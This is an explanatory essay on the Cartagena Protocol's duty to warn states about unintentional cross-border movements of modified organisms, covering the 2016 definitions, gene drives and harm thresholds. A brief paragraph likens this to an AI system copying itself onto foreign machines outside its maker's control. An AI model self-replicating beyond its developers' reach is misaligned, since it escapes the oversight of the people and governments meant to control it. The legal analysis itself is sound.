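# Duties to notify other states when modified organisms cross borders by accident, and whether they suit self-copying AI

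## The Cartagena Protocol and its rule on accidental spread

Genetically modified fish might escape from a hatchery into a river that flows into another country. Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an environmental treaty with 173 members, requires the state where the escape happened to warn every country the fish may reach if they are likely to do significant harm there. It must do so as soon as it knows, even if the fish have not yet crossed the border.

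The Protocol supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty on conserving the variety of living things, which has 196 Parties according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). It is a separate treaty that binds only those that ratify it, and only Parties to the Convention may join. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 29 January 2000, after four years of talks, and it took effect on 11 September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. The CBD Secretariat's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) shows 173 Parties in July 2026, including Brazil, China, India and the European Union, which could join because the Protocol is open to regional organisations. The newest Party, Sierra Leone, joined in 2020.

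Article 1 of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) sets the aim of an adequate level of protection when people transfer, handle or use modified organisms that may harm biological diversity. It also covers human health, and focuses on organisms that cross borders. It invokes the precautionary approach, under which governments facing a threat of serious environmental damage should not delay protective measures for lack of full scientific certainty.

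### What the treaty covers

The treaty uses the term "living modified organism" for any living thing that carries a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology.

The protocol counts as alive any biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including viruses, viroids (tiny infectious particles that attack plants) and even sterile organisms. It defines "modern biotechnology" as laboratory work on nucleic acids, such as recombinant DNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. Either technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and must not be one that breeders traditionally use.

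The Protocol covers a maize kernel with an inserted gene, whether the buyer means to plant it or eat it, because the kernel can still germinate. It does not cover flour from the same maize, or a wheat variety produced by ordinary crossing. The draft article on accidental spread once also covered "products thereof", but the chair of the talks removed those words, according to the CBD Secretariat's record of the negotiations, *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2003). The Protocol also does not apply to the cross-border movement of medicines for humans where other international agreements or organisations deal with them.

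### Planned shipments need consent

Most of the Protocol's procedural articles concern organisms that somebody means to send abroad. This focus comes from the parent Convention, whose negotiators disagreed about whether the world needed common biosafety rules at all, according to IUCN's *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2003), by Ruth Mackenzie, Françoise Burhenne-Guilmin, Antonio La Viña and colleagues. They settled on a clause telling the Parties to consider a protocol. The clause singled out one procedure, advance informed agreement, under which organisms may not cross the border until the importing state has received the facts and consented. The Parties kept that emphasis when they opened negotiations in 1995.

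There was also a practical case for requiring consent. The Protocol's preamble notes that many countries, especially developing ones, have limited means of coping with the risks. A consent rule partly makes up for this by holding back the shipment until the importing government has the information it needs, and by letting that government charge whoever filed the notification for the risk assessment.

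Take a company that wants to sell modified maize seed, for planting, in a country that has never received it. The procedure runs as follows:

- Before the first shipment, the exporting state notifies the importing state's authority in writing, or makes the company do it.
- The authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notification.
- Within 270 days of receiving it, the authority approves the import (with or without conditions), prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Days spent waiting for extra information do not count.
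- If the authority misses either deadline, its silence does not amount to consent.

The importing state may refuse the maize even when there is too little scientific evidence to show how much harm it would do. It may also reconsider its decision in light of new evidence.

This full procedure covers only organisms that the importer will introduce into the environment. Organisms in transit are exempt, as are those going to a laboratory or other contained facility that meets the importing state's standards. Grain for food, feed or processing is subject to a lighter procedure. A Party that approves such a crop for domestic use must inform the others within fifteen days, and each then decides under its own law whether to let the grain in.

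### Why accidents need a different rule

None of these procedures work for an escape. The Protocol defines export and import as intentional movements, and an exporter or importer as a person who arranges one. When a flooded river carries modified fish across a border, there is no exporter or importer. Nobody files a notification, so the 90 and 270 days never start to run, and the country downstream has no chance to refuse. It can still use information that comes early enough to act on, and the upstream government will often be best placed to supply it.

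Negotiators saw the gap early. The IUCN guide reproduces a list of points on which government experts reached consensus at a meeting in Madrid in 1995, before the formal talks began, and unintended movement across borders is on it. The Protocol deals with the problem in two places. Article 16 requires each Party to take measures to prevent such movements in the first place, for instance by demanding a risk assessment before anyone first releases an organism. Article 17 applies when prevention has failed or looks likely to. In plain words, its four paragraphs come to this:

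1. A Party that knows of a release under its jurisdiction which may send a modified organism across a border by accident, with significant harm likely, must promptly warn the states concerned, the Protocol's public registry and, where appropriate, international organisations.
2. Each Party must register a contact point for receiving such warnings by the day the Protocol takes effect for it.
3. A warning should describe the organism, the release, the possible harm and the options for managing it, and name someone who can answer questions.
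4. The Party where the release occurred must immediately consult the states that are or may be affected, so that they can decide how to respond, including by emergency measures.

The first paragraph of Article 17 places the duty on governments. A company or laboratory that loses an organism has no direct duty under the article, so the government has to arrange its domestic law to ensure that it hears about the loss. The duty also covers more states than the consent procedure, advance informed agreement, which operates only between Parties. For accidental movements, the Protocol widens its definition of transboundary movement so that a Party must also warn states that are not Parties.

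The warned state also gets much less than an importing state. It has no veto, and Article 17 gives it no right to have the state of origin clean up or pay. The drafting history suggests that governments knowingly left out help from the state of origin. According to the CBD Secretariat's record, the talks began with separate draft articles on accidental movements and on emergency measures, which delegates merged at the fourth of six working sessions. The merged draft still contained a disputed right for an affected Party to request emergency assistance from the state of origin. At the fifth session delegates struggled to agree on liability and responsibility, and the resulting text no longer mentioned assistance, or action at the state of origin's expense to limit the damage and prevent further releases. The chair later cut a reference to socio-economic well-being, leaving a duty to notify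 and consult that everybody could accept.

Article 27 of the Protocol left rules on liability for later, and the Parties eventually set them out in a separate treaty, the Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which has been in force since 2018. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists 55 Parties to this treaty, far fewer than the Cartagena Protocol has. Under the Cartagena Protocol itself, an affected Party may ask the Party of origin to take back or destroy the organism at its own expense only if the movement was illegal, meaning that it broke the domestic rules by which a Party carries out the Protocol.

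### The registry and the governing body

Article 17 warnings must go to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's public online registry. Parties also use it to publish their biosafety laws, summaries of their risk assessments, their final decisions on imports and releases, and information about illegal movements. The registry lists the Article 17 contact points too, so a government can look up whom to call after an escape.

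The Clearing-House contains only what governments choose or remember to submit. Article 20, which set it up, includes no power to investigate an escape or to pursue a state that has failed to report one. If the Clearing-House has no record of an escape, there may have been none, or nobody may have reported it.

The other institution is the Meeting of the Parties, the Protocol's governing body. The conference of the parent Convention also serves as this body, but only the Protocol's own Parties take its decisions. States outside the Protocol can attend as observers. The body reviews how Parties carry out the treaty and decides how often, and in what form, they must report on it. These national reports provide evidence on accidental releases in addition to the warnings themselves. The body can also settle what the treaty's terms mean in practice, as it did in 2016 for "unintentional transboundary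 movement", a phrase the Protocol uses but does not define.

The Protocol's parties meet every two years alongside the Convention's conference. The results of their latest meeting, in Yerevan in October 2026, included a decision on assessing the risks of modified organisms (CBD Secretariat, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). The next conference is due in Ecuador in 2028.

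### The producers outside the Protocol

The Protocol has 173 Parties, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, all major producers of modified crops, are not among them. Australia, Chile and Russia are not Parties either. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed the Protocol but did not ratify it, and the other three never signed, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's list. The United States cannot currently join the Protocol because it has not ratified the parent Convention.

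This pattern dates from the negotiations, when Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States bargained together as the Miami Group, a bloc of agricultural exporters. Of the six, only Uruguay has since become a Party, in 2012.

Article 17 can require a Party to warn a non-Party that has no matching duty. If modified maize spread by accident from Mexico, a Party, into Texas, and the article's other conditions held, Mexico would have to warn the United States. If the maize spread the other way, the United States would have no duty under the Protocol to warn Mexico, because it is not a Party.

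A non-Party may still have a duty to notify under customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Mackenzie and colleagues argue in the IUCN guide that custom already requires prompt notice and consultation in environmental emergencies that cross borders, and that non-Parties must therefore warn their neighbours about escaped organisms too. They present the guide as an explanation of the treaty, not an authoritative reading. Even if they are right, a non-Party would have to give notice but would not have to follow Article 17's specific procedures, such as posting to the Clearing-House or covering the listed points. There is also a smaller gap when a Party needs to warn a non-Party, because the non-Party has no obligation to register a contact point and the Protocol does not specify which of its offices to warn.

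The rule matters for AI because software, like a living organism, can multiply outside its maker's control. An AI system that copied itself onto machines abroad would arrive much as the fish do, without an exporter applying for permission or a government having the chance to refuse it.

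## What makes a border crossing unintentional

Article 17 applies only to unintentional crossings, and for thirteen years after the Protocol took effect its Parties had no agreed account of what that meant. They settled on one in Cancún in December 2016, in decision CP-VIII/16, which appears under the name of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) as the CBD's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures* (2016). The decision contains two "operational definitions":

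- In an unintentional transboundary movement, a modified organism "has inadvertently crossed the national borders of a Party" where its release took place. Article 17 applies only if the organism is also likely to do significant harm in the states it reaches or may reach.
- An illegal transboundary movement is one "carried out in contravention of the domestic measures to implement the Protocol" that the Party concerned has adopted.

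"Inadvertently" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret. A maize plant has no intentions, so the word must refer to some person's lack of intention, but the definition doesn't specify whose. It could be the grower who released the organism, whoever carried it over the border, or the government. The Protocol elsewhere treats an export as an intentional movement that some person arranges, so the word most naturally refers to the intentions of the people who release or move the organism. If only the government's intentions counted, smuggling modified seed abroad would be an accident even though the smuggler meant to do it.

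In everyday use, "inadvertent" can mean either unintended or unnoticed. If a grower knows that pollen will blow into the next country but does not intend it to, the crossing is inadvertent only in the first sense. This distinction matters little for most organisms but a great deal for gene drives.

"Released" means the organism must have entered the environment inside a Party before it crossed. Approved plantings and escapes both count. A sealed container of modified seed passing through a port counts only if it breaks open. The definition is in the past tense ("has crossed"), but Article 17 covers a release that may lead to a crossing. A working definition cannot narrow the treaty, so the duty to warn before the organism arrives still applies.

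"Illegal" refers to domestic law. If neither country has passed biosafety rules, no movement between them can be illegal, however reckless it was. A person's state of mind matters only if the domestic rule makes it relevant. "The Party concerned" could be the country the organism left or the country it entered. Article 25, the Protocol's article on illegal movements, is consistent with either reading, since it requires every Party to prevent and, if appropriate, punish movements that break its own rules.

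### How the Parties arrived at the wording

Before 2016, governments used the labels "unintentional" and "illegal" loosely. In 2005 Japan reported to the Biosafety Clearing-House that it had probably received shipments of Bt10, a modified maize that growers abroad had planted by mistake. The report was recorded as an illegal movement, according to the CBD's *Capacity-building for detection, prevention and control of illegal transboundary movements* (2012). Another government, from the UN's Western European and Others Group, described one incident as a release that was both unintended and illegal.

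The Parties took up the problem at their 2014 meeting in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Decision BS-VII/10, the CBD's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures*, invited governments to submit actual cases of unintentional movement and their views on how such movements differ from illegal ones and what information states should exchange about them. The Secretariat was to use the replies to suggest clarifications to the Compliance Committee, which reviews how well Parties meet their obligations.

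That committee had recommended clarifying the distinction, and campaigners at the meeting supported it. They seem to have worried that careless companies would pass off avoidable losses as accidents. Ecoropa's *Article 17* (2014), a statement on behalf of several civil society groups, ended its remarks on the subject with "Due diligence needs a high standard!" The final definitions contain no such standard, so a crossing can be inadvertent whether the company took every precaution or none. Only domestic law distinguishes between the two cases.

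A workshop of the Protocol's network of testing laboratories wrote the next draft, which gave operational definitions of both terms, the International Institute for Sustainable Development reported (IISD, 2015). The chemists and biologists in such laboratories are often the people who find an unapproved gene in a sample. Their test can identify the gene but cannot show whether the seed blew in, fell off a lorry or came in under a false label, and somebody then has to decide which article of the treaty applies.

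In Cancún on 9 December 2016, Guatemala, Mexico and the European Union welcomed the definitions, while Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Ecuador, Iran, Paraguay, Uganda and Uruguay opposed them as "significantly broader than the Protocol provisions", according to IISD (2016). Several of the objectors are large exporters of modified crops, though that hardly explains why Iran or Uganda objected. Argentina and Canada were not Parties to the Protocol, so they could argue but not take part in the decision. The matter went to informal consultations.

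Article 17 has only ever required warnings about organisms likely to do significant harm. Still, the objectors' fear is understandable. Modified pollen and spilled grain cross borders all the time, mostly without consequence. If every such crossing counted as an "unintentional transboundary movement", with no further condition, an exporting country might be expected to send a warning each time.

The adopted wording deals with the problem by separating the definition of an unintentional movement from the duty to notify. A harmless crossing still counts as an unintentional movement, but Article 17 "only" applies where significant harm is likely. Under a footnote, the definitions replace all earlier drafts, including the Compliance Committee's, so nobody can cite a broader draft as the agreed meaning. The harm clause looks very much like a concession made to reach agreement, although the decision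 gives no reasons.

The objectors also got a decision with fairly weak legal force. The Parties deemed it appropriate to use the definitions to help carry out the Protocol and encouraged one another to use them in national reports, but they did not amend the treaty. A court interpreting Article 17 could still take the decision as good evidence of how the Parties understand the defined terms.

The European Union and Brazil, which disagreed over the definitions, both opposed another proposal, to study gaps in emergency measures and the need for standards. The decision only urges Parties to send the Clearing-House any guidance they have.

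### Why the label matters

The two labels lead to different remedies.

| | Unintentional movement (Article 17) | Illegal movement (Article 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Must significant harm be likely? | Yes | No |
| What can the affected state expect? | A warning and consultation | It may ask the Party of origin to take back or destroy the organism at that Party's expense |
| Can it apply before the organism crosses? | Yes | The removal request presupposes a movement |
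| Does it reach non-Parties? | A Party must warn them too | No, only movements between Parties |

An affected government would often want both an early warning, while it can still set traps or inspect fields, and removal of the organism afterwards. However, Article 25 only lets the affected Party request removal and does not specify what happens if the Party of origin declines. Removal is also of little use once the organism has bred, since a government can hardly send back fish that have spread through a river as it could a shipment of seed.

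The definitions allow a crossing to be both inadvertent and illegal, since the first depends on what people meant and the second on what the rules allowed. The CBD's 2012 paper gives an example from an Asian Party, where importers brought in modified killifish, zebra danios (a small aquarium fish) and maize without realising that they were modified. The authorities classed the imports as illegal, recalled and disposed of the organisms, and made the importers take steps to prevent a repeat.

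When a crossing is both unintentional and illegal, the duties attached to both labels apply. A state of origin that called an escape "illegal" and left it to the police would still have to warn its neighbours if the harm clause was met, and it could be asked to pay for the removal even if it sent the warning promptly.

### Four cases

The first case is pollen that crosses a border from an approved field of modified maize. Pollen counts as a living organism under the Protocol. The release was deliberate and lawful, but nobody meant the pollen to cross, though anyone who knows maize could have predicted it. Most readers of the definition would call the crossing inadvertent. The Protocol's text seems to support this reading, because Article 16 gives a risk assessment before an organism's first release as one way to prevent unintentional movements, which makes sense only if an approved release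 can lead to one.

The crossing is probably also illegal if the grower planted closer to the border than the permit allowed. If the grower kept to the permit, the neighbouring government may still object that it never approved this maize and that its own law bans it. The words "carried out" weaken this objection, since they suggest an act by a person, and the pollen was carried by wind. In practice the harm clause will often settle the matter. Pollen landing on a field of ordinary maize is unlikely to do significant harm to biodiversity, but pollen reaching wild relatives of the crop is a more serious concern.

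When farmers carry modified seed over a border, the crossing is deliberate, and it is illegal where the rules require approval. In the late 1990s, for example, farmers in southern Brazil planted modified soybeans smuggled in from Argentina, before Brazil allowed the crop. Such a crossing falls outside Article 17 unless "inadvertently" refers to the government's intentions.

This result is awkward because the neighbour would benefit from a warning just as much as if the seed had blown across the border. Article 25 fills part of the gap by requiring each Party to report illegal movements that concern it to the Clearing-House. But these reports may come late, and governments had made little use of the system. According to the CBD's 2012 paper, there had been two reports of illegal movements since the Protocol's adoption.

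The case changes if the farmer moves the seed deliberately but believes it is ordinary. The definition concerns the modified organism's crossing, which the farmer did not intend, so "inadvertently" fits quite well. The crossing may also be illegal.

When fish escape from a pen and swim across a border, the movement is clearly unintentional. Nobody meant the fish to leave, the escape is itself the release, and the fish cross unaided. Whether the movement is also illegal depends on how they got out. If a storm broke nets that met every requirement, there may be no breach of domestic law. If the operator had skipped inspections that the permit required, the neighbouring state could argue that the movement was illegal, though the operator might reply that it broke the rules on keeping fish but never "carried out" a movement. The definitions do not resolve this, but a country could do so by making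 it an offence under its own biosafety law to let an organism escape across a border.

Unapproved grain in a cargo is the most confusing of the four cases. Someone meant to ship the grain, but not the unapproved variety in it, so the modified organism has crossed the border unintentionally, much as with the farmer's seed. The definition also requires a release in the country the cargo came from. Bt10 would easily meet that condition, because growers had planted the maize there. If the unapproved grain was mixed in at a port warehouse and had never been planted in that country, there may have been no release there.

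Bt10 also shows how an importing country can be left without help from either article. The European Union took emergency measures against Bt10 maize and two unapproved kinds of rice, LL601 and Bt63, because the products were illegal, not because anyone had identified harmful effects. Article 17 would not apply without likely harm. Article 25 does not depend on harm, but its removal request goes to a Party of origin, and the Bt10 maize came from the United States, which is not a Party. Japan and the European Union had to rely on their own border controls.

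### How a gene drive spreads

Nobody designed the organisms in these four cases to spread through wild populations. A gene drive is different because it is built to spread.

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A gene that sits on only one copy therefore reaches about half the offspring. With a gene drive the share can exceed 90 per cent, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026), an article from a genetics education site. The best-known engineered version relies on CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place:

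1. The drive sits on one chromosome. It contains the genes for an enzyme that cuts DNA and for a guide that leads the enzyme to one particular spot.
2. In the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the other chromosome at the matching spot.
3. The cell repairs the cut by using the intact chromosome as a template, and so copies the drive across.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, and nearly every egg or sperm does too.

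If a mosquito with one copy of an ordinary gene has 100 offspring with a mate that lacks it, about 50 inherit it. With a gene drive that achieves 95 per cent inheritance, about 95 do, and each of those can pass it on at the same rate.

The effect compounds over generations. Let *p* be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry the drive. If mosquitoes mate at random, a fraction *p*² have two copies and always pass the drive on. A fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) have one copy and pass it on 95 per cent of the time. The share in the next generation is then

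*p*² + 0.95 × 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Replace 0.95 with the usual 0.5 and the formula gives *p* again, so an ordinary gene that starts at 1 per cent stays there, chance aside. The drive does not stay there:

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% |
| 7 | 1% | 58% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

This idealised calculation assumes that the drive doesn't harm its carriers and that no mosquito has a mutation that prevents the cut. Real drives face both problems, and resistance can stop a drive altogether. But the calculation shows why a border offers so little protection. A few carriers that fly or ride across may be enough to start the same rise on the other side.

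### Can a foreseen crossing be inadvertent?

Suppose Tanzania approved the release of gene-drive mosquitoes to fight malaria at home, and its risk assessment predicted they would reach Kenya within a few years. Would their arrival be inadvertent?

There is a decent argument that a crossing can be foreseen and still be unintentional. Nobody in the example sends mosquitoes to Kenya, and people regularly foresee things they do not intend, as the maize grower foresees the drifting pollen. Article 17 covers a release that "may lead" to an unintentional movement, so the drafters must have thought that a government could see such a movement coming. If foresight made a crossing intentional, Article 17 would also have the perverse effect of covering a government that never looked at the risk but not one that studied it carefully.

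The opposing argument is that a crossing is intentional if the project depends on it. Malaria mosquitoes cross borders, so a country that cleared its own could expect more to arrive from next door. A project might therefore count on its gene drive spreading through the whole region, and it would be strange to call that spread inadvertent. Third World Network, a Malaysia-based advocacy group critical of the technology, also argues that the self-spreading nature of gene drives makes movement across borders "a near inevitability". On this view, the release is a kind of export, and Tanzania would need Kenya's agreement first.

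Kenya's rights depend on how the crossing is classified. If it counts as intentional and the consent procedure applies, Kenya may refuse it, even where evidence of harm is limited. If it counts as inadvertent, Kenya is entitled only to a warning and consultation, and only where significant harm is likely. A government would approve the mosquito only if it did not expect significant harm to its neighbour, so it could conclude in good faith that it owed Kenya nothing under Article 17.

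That is the best reason to require neighbours' consent before any release. Nobody can recall a gene drive once it is loose, as Third World Network stresses, so a warning after the release leaves the neighbour with few options. Some opponents would go further. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that when the parent Convention's Parties adopted a precautionary approach to gene drives in 2018, a representative of the peasants' movement La Via Campesina told the press that they should have imposed a clear moratorium. The 2018 decision covers the consent, where appropriate, of indigenous peoples and local communities whom a release may affect, but it gives neighbouring governments no veto.

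A consent rule would also have drawbacks. The existing procedure was designed for a shipment with an exporter, an importer and a destination. Tanzania borders eight countries, all Parties to the Protocol, and a gene drive might eventually reach more distant countries too. If each had to agree, any one could block a measure the rest wanted against a disease that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Supporters of consent can answer that without it, one government decides for all nine.

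The wording of the 2016 definition makes most sense if a crossing's status depends on whether the project relies on it. If a plan needs the gene drive to spread abroad, it is hard to argue that the drive crossed the border "inadvertently". The word still fits if the developers foresaw a crossing and tried to prevent it, for example by choosing an island or a drive that fades after some generations. The danger is that a developer could deny that a crossing was either intentional or unintentional, arguing that nobody exported anything and nothing happened by accident. The 2016 definitions do not exclude that argument, so neighbouring states would be wise to agree on the terms before a release.

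### What the Parties have decided since

The Parties have so far worked on assessing the risks of gene drives and have not addressed the consent question. In 2022 they set up an expert group to write guidance, which they welcomed at their meeting in Cali, Colombia, in decision CP-11/7 of 30 October 2024. The voluntary guidance helps governments assess organisms with engineered gene drives case by case. The decision, published by the CBD, also called for training in such assessments.

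In its *Outcome Statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, welcomed the Cali outcomes as a turning point. In April 2026 the CBD Secretariat asked for information on how the guidance had worked in practice.

The draft that delegates prepared for the October 2026 meeting in Yerevan allowed for at most two more sets of voluntary guidance. The candidates, all still in brackets in the CBD text, included modified algae, fish and microorganisms. Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Biodiversity and Traditional Knowledge* (2026) reports that fish was selected and that the idea had been around for a long time. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *LM Fish* traces the discussions back to 2014.

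Such guidance can help a government judge whether an escaped fish or a drifting mosquito is likely to do significant harm, and so whether Article 17 applies, but it cannot settle whether a foreseen crossing is inadvertent.

### Where the field projects stand

The question has not yet arisen in practice. Target Malaria, an international research consortium, spent years preparing for gene-drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. It released sterile modified males there in 2019 and a second modified strain in August 2025, neither of which carried a gene drive. Within two weeks of the second release, the government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country.

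In Tanzania, by contrast, scientists have built a gene-drive mosquito, according to GeneBites. In June 2026, researchers at a conference in Arusha backed the technology as a promising tool against malaria. Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute's Transmission Zero project said the aim is a mosquito that can no longer carry or transmit the parasite, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

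Not every modified mosquito raises the problem. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes a new trial in that country. Since 2024, Djibouti has released the British company Oxitec's modified males, whose daughters die before adulthood. The gene therefore becomes rarer once the releases stop. If some of the males flew into Ethiopia, their crossing would be unintentional in the ordinary way, and the gene would soon die out there.

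## When the duty to notify arises

A government does not have to warn its neighbours every time a modified organism crosses a border by accident, or looks as if it might. Under Article 17(1) of the Protocol, five conditions must all hold:

1. Something has happened under the Party's jurisdiction. The treaty's word for this is an "occurrence".
2. It has resulted in a release.
3. The release leads, or may lead, to an unintentional crossing into another state.
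4. The organism is likely to have "significant adverse effects" on biodiversity there. In judging this, the Party must also consider risks to people's health.
5. The Party knows about it.

Negotiators argued over nearly all of this wording. In February 1998 their options still ranged from no article to a very broad duty. One option in *主席关于第 1、1 之二和 15－27 条的说明* (Koester, 1998), a note by the chair of the talks, would have required a Party to give immediate warning of any known release that might cross a border, whether or not harm was likely. By the last working session a year later, delegates had a single draft with the disputed words in square brackets. The Convention on Biological Diversity issued an annotated version, so readers can compare what delegates dropped with what they kept.

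| Point at issue | Wording dropped | Wording adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of occurrence | "unforeseen" or "unintentional" | no adjective |
| Chance of a crossing | "presents a significant likelihood of" | "may lead" to |
| Chance of harm | "may" have adverse effects | "is likely to" have them |
| Size of harm | any "adverse effects" | "significant adverse effects" |
| Who gets the warning | affected "Parties" | affected "States" |

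The choices on the occurrence, the crossing and the recipients made the duty broader, while both choices on harm made it narrower.

### An occurrence and a release

The Protocol defines neither "occurrence" nor "release". IUCN's *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* suggests that an occurrence could be an accidental escape, a failure of safety measures, or the discovery that an organism has spread unexpectedly inside the country. An approved planting would not normally count unless somebody had already identified that it might lead to an unintentional crossing. In that case, in the guide's view, customary law requires the government to consult its neighbours beforehand.

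The dropped adjectives support this reading. If "unforeseen" had stayed in, a government whose own risk assessment predicted the crossing would not have had to report it. Koester's note also contained a clause, absent from the adopted article, that would have required governments to tell their neighbours about any planned activity with modified organisms that might have effects across the border.

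A near miss does not trigger the duty either, because Article 17 requires a release. If a flood is rising around a tank of modified fish but the walls are holding, the article does not yet apply. The parent Convention might apply, since its Article 14 covers "imminent" danger to another state's biodiversity, but Article 14 binds governments only "as far as possible and as appropriate".

IUCN takes jurisdiction to cover a state's land, its territorial sea and adjoining maritime zones, and any ship or aircraft registered there, so the duty to notify could fall on more than one state. At the August 1998 session, a co-chair asked delegates to imagine that Party A imports an organism from Party B on a ship of Party C, which crashes off the coast of Party D. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *5th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety (BSWG-5)* (1998), some delegates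 wanted the Party of origin to be responsible because it would have the technical information. Others feared that passing responsibility around would delay the warning.

The adopted text gives the duty to whichever Party has jurisdiction over the release. That seems to mean C, whose flag the ship flies, and perhaps also D if the wreck is in its waters and the organism may spread further. B probably knows the most about the organism but does not have to warn anyone.

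### A possible crossing but a likely harm

The duty requires less certainty that the organism will cross a border than that it will cause harm. IUCN suggests that a release close to a border may be enough to presume that the organism could cross, though this may be hard to establish for a release further inland. For harm, delegates chose "is likely to" over "may", although they had been warned in the annotated draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity that it might require more certainty.

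The Protocol does not define "likely", but if it means more probable than not, this combination has the odd result that a state must warn of some small risks but not of some much larger ones. If modified fish have a 5 per cent chance of reaching the next country and, once there, an 80 per cent chance of significantly harming a native species, the overall chance of harm is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 per cent, and the state of origin must give a warning. If the fish are certain to cross and have a 30 per cent chance of doing the same harm, the state has no duty to warn because the harm is not "likely", even though the risk is more than seven times as great.

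This calculation assumes that the fish arrive, and rates harm as likely or unlikely on that basis. The wording fits that approach because it requires the organism, not the escape, to be likely to do harm. If governments multiplied the chance of arrival by the chance of harm, very few escapes would qualify, and there would have been little point in writing "may lead".

The duty also depends on the kind of harm. A farmer loses money if drifting modified pollen means their maize can no longer be sold as organic, but biodiversity may be unaffected. Malaysia proposed that the article also cover socio-economic concerns and risks to agriculture, according to the CBD Secretariat's record of the negotiations, but the final text includes neither.

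It is less clear whether harm to human health alone triggers the duty to notify. Read literally, Article 17 treats health as something to consider when assessing harm to biodiversity, so a modified virus that made people ill but did not affect wildlife would not trigger the duty. The IUCN guide is looser and at one point mentions effects on biodiversity and human health side by side. A government that relied on the literal reading and did not report such a virus would be taking a considerable legal risk and an even greater political one.

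The Protocol does not define "significant", although the annotated draft called it a value term that might need a definition. IUCN cites the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, which takes the word to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. That is a lower threshold than the word suggests, and it still leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

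### When nobody knows how harmful the organism is

Suppose modified maize escapes from a trial in southern Mexico and might reach western Guatemala, where wild relatives of maize grow. Nobody has tested whether the inserted gene would spread among them. Must Mexico warn Guatemala?

On a strict reading, the state need not notify others, because nobody can yet show that harm is likely. The drafting history and the rest of the treaty favour this view. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* applies in general to organisms that "may" have adverse effects, so its drafters could have used that weaker word in Article 17 but chose not to. Its import rules expressly allow a government to act despite a lack of scientific certainty, while Article 17 has no such provision. The 2016 operational definition, which the Biosafety Clearing-House reproduces, also applies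 Article 17 "only if" significant harm is likely.

In its guide, IUCN prefers to apply precaution when judging whether an organism may cross a border, whether harm is likely and whether that harm would be significant, because Article 1 places the whole Protocol under the precautionary approach. IUCN considers precaution especially relevant in places where a crop originated or is genetically diverse, as in the maize example.

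Another argument for this reading is that Guatemala could refuse to import the same maize on thin evidence of harm. It would be strange if Mexico needed much better evidence before merely telling Guatemala that the maize was on its way.

The usual reply is that buyers may reject a country's grain once they hear of an escape, even if the organism later proves harmless, and that a government required to report every unexplained risk would send many warnings nobody could use.

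The strict reading fits the wording better, and a government should not treat "likely" as if it meant "possible". But a lack of evidence does not show that the plant is safe, and Mexico could still ask what the gene does. If the gene protects the plant from insects, it might well help a wild relative to spread, and there would be a fair case for calling harm likely before anyone ran a field trial. The case would be much weaker for a gene that only changes the colour of the kernels.

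### The state of origin decides

Mexico would make this judgement about plants in Guatemala. Guatemalan botanists would probably know more about them, but Article 17 requires Mexico to consult Guatemala only once the conditions are met, including that harm is likely. A government that wrongly decides harm to its neighbour is unlikely may therefore never hear the facts that would change its mind. It also has a reason to reach that conclusion, since a warning may reduce its exports while the ecological damage happens in the neighbouring country.

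In practice, governments have decided alone whether the duty applies. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional Transboundary Movements of Living Modified Organisms and Emergency Measures (Article 17)* (2012) describes how Mexico and the Netherlands each contained modified organisms after a release. Both considered that a crossing was not likely and took no further steps under Article 17. But the article requires only that a crossing "may" happen, so if the summary is accurate, both countries used too high a threshold.

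Sweden found a modified potato that it had authorised only for field trials growing among another modified potato that was approved for sale. It saw no environmental risk. It told the other EU countries that grew the approved potato, but did not tell the Clearing-House or any country outside the EU, because it saw no risk of the potato crossing a border. All three governments may have been right about the risk, but potentially affected countries outside these exchanges had no opportunity to check.

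According to the CBD Secretariat, Brazil had proposed a provision for a Party that suspected an accidental movement into its territory. In Koester's note, the suspected Party of origin would have had to investigate immediately and, if the suspicion proved correct, send a warning and act to limit the damage. Under the adopted article, a concerned neighbouring state can ask questions, but the article does not oblige the other government to investigate.

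### What a government "knows"

The warning is due as soon as the Party knows of "the above situation", but it is not entirely clear what the government has to know. The phrase could mean all the other conditions together, in which case a ministry that knew the fish were out but had not looked into the likely harm would have no duty yet. IUCN ties the timing to knowledge of the occurrence. This seems the better view, because otherwise a ministry could put off the duty by not asking its biologists about the harm.

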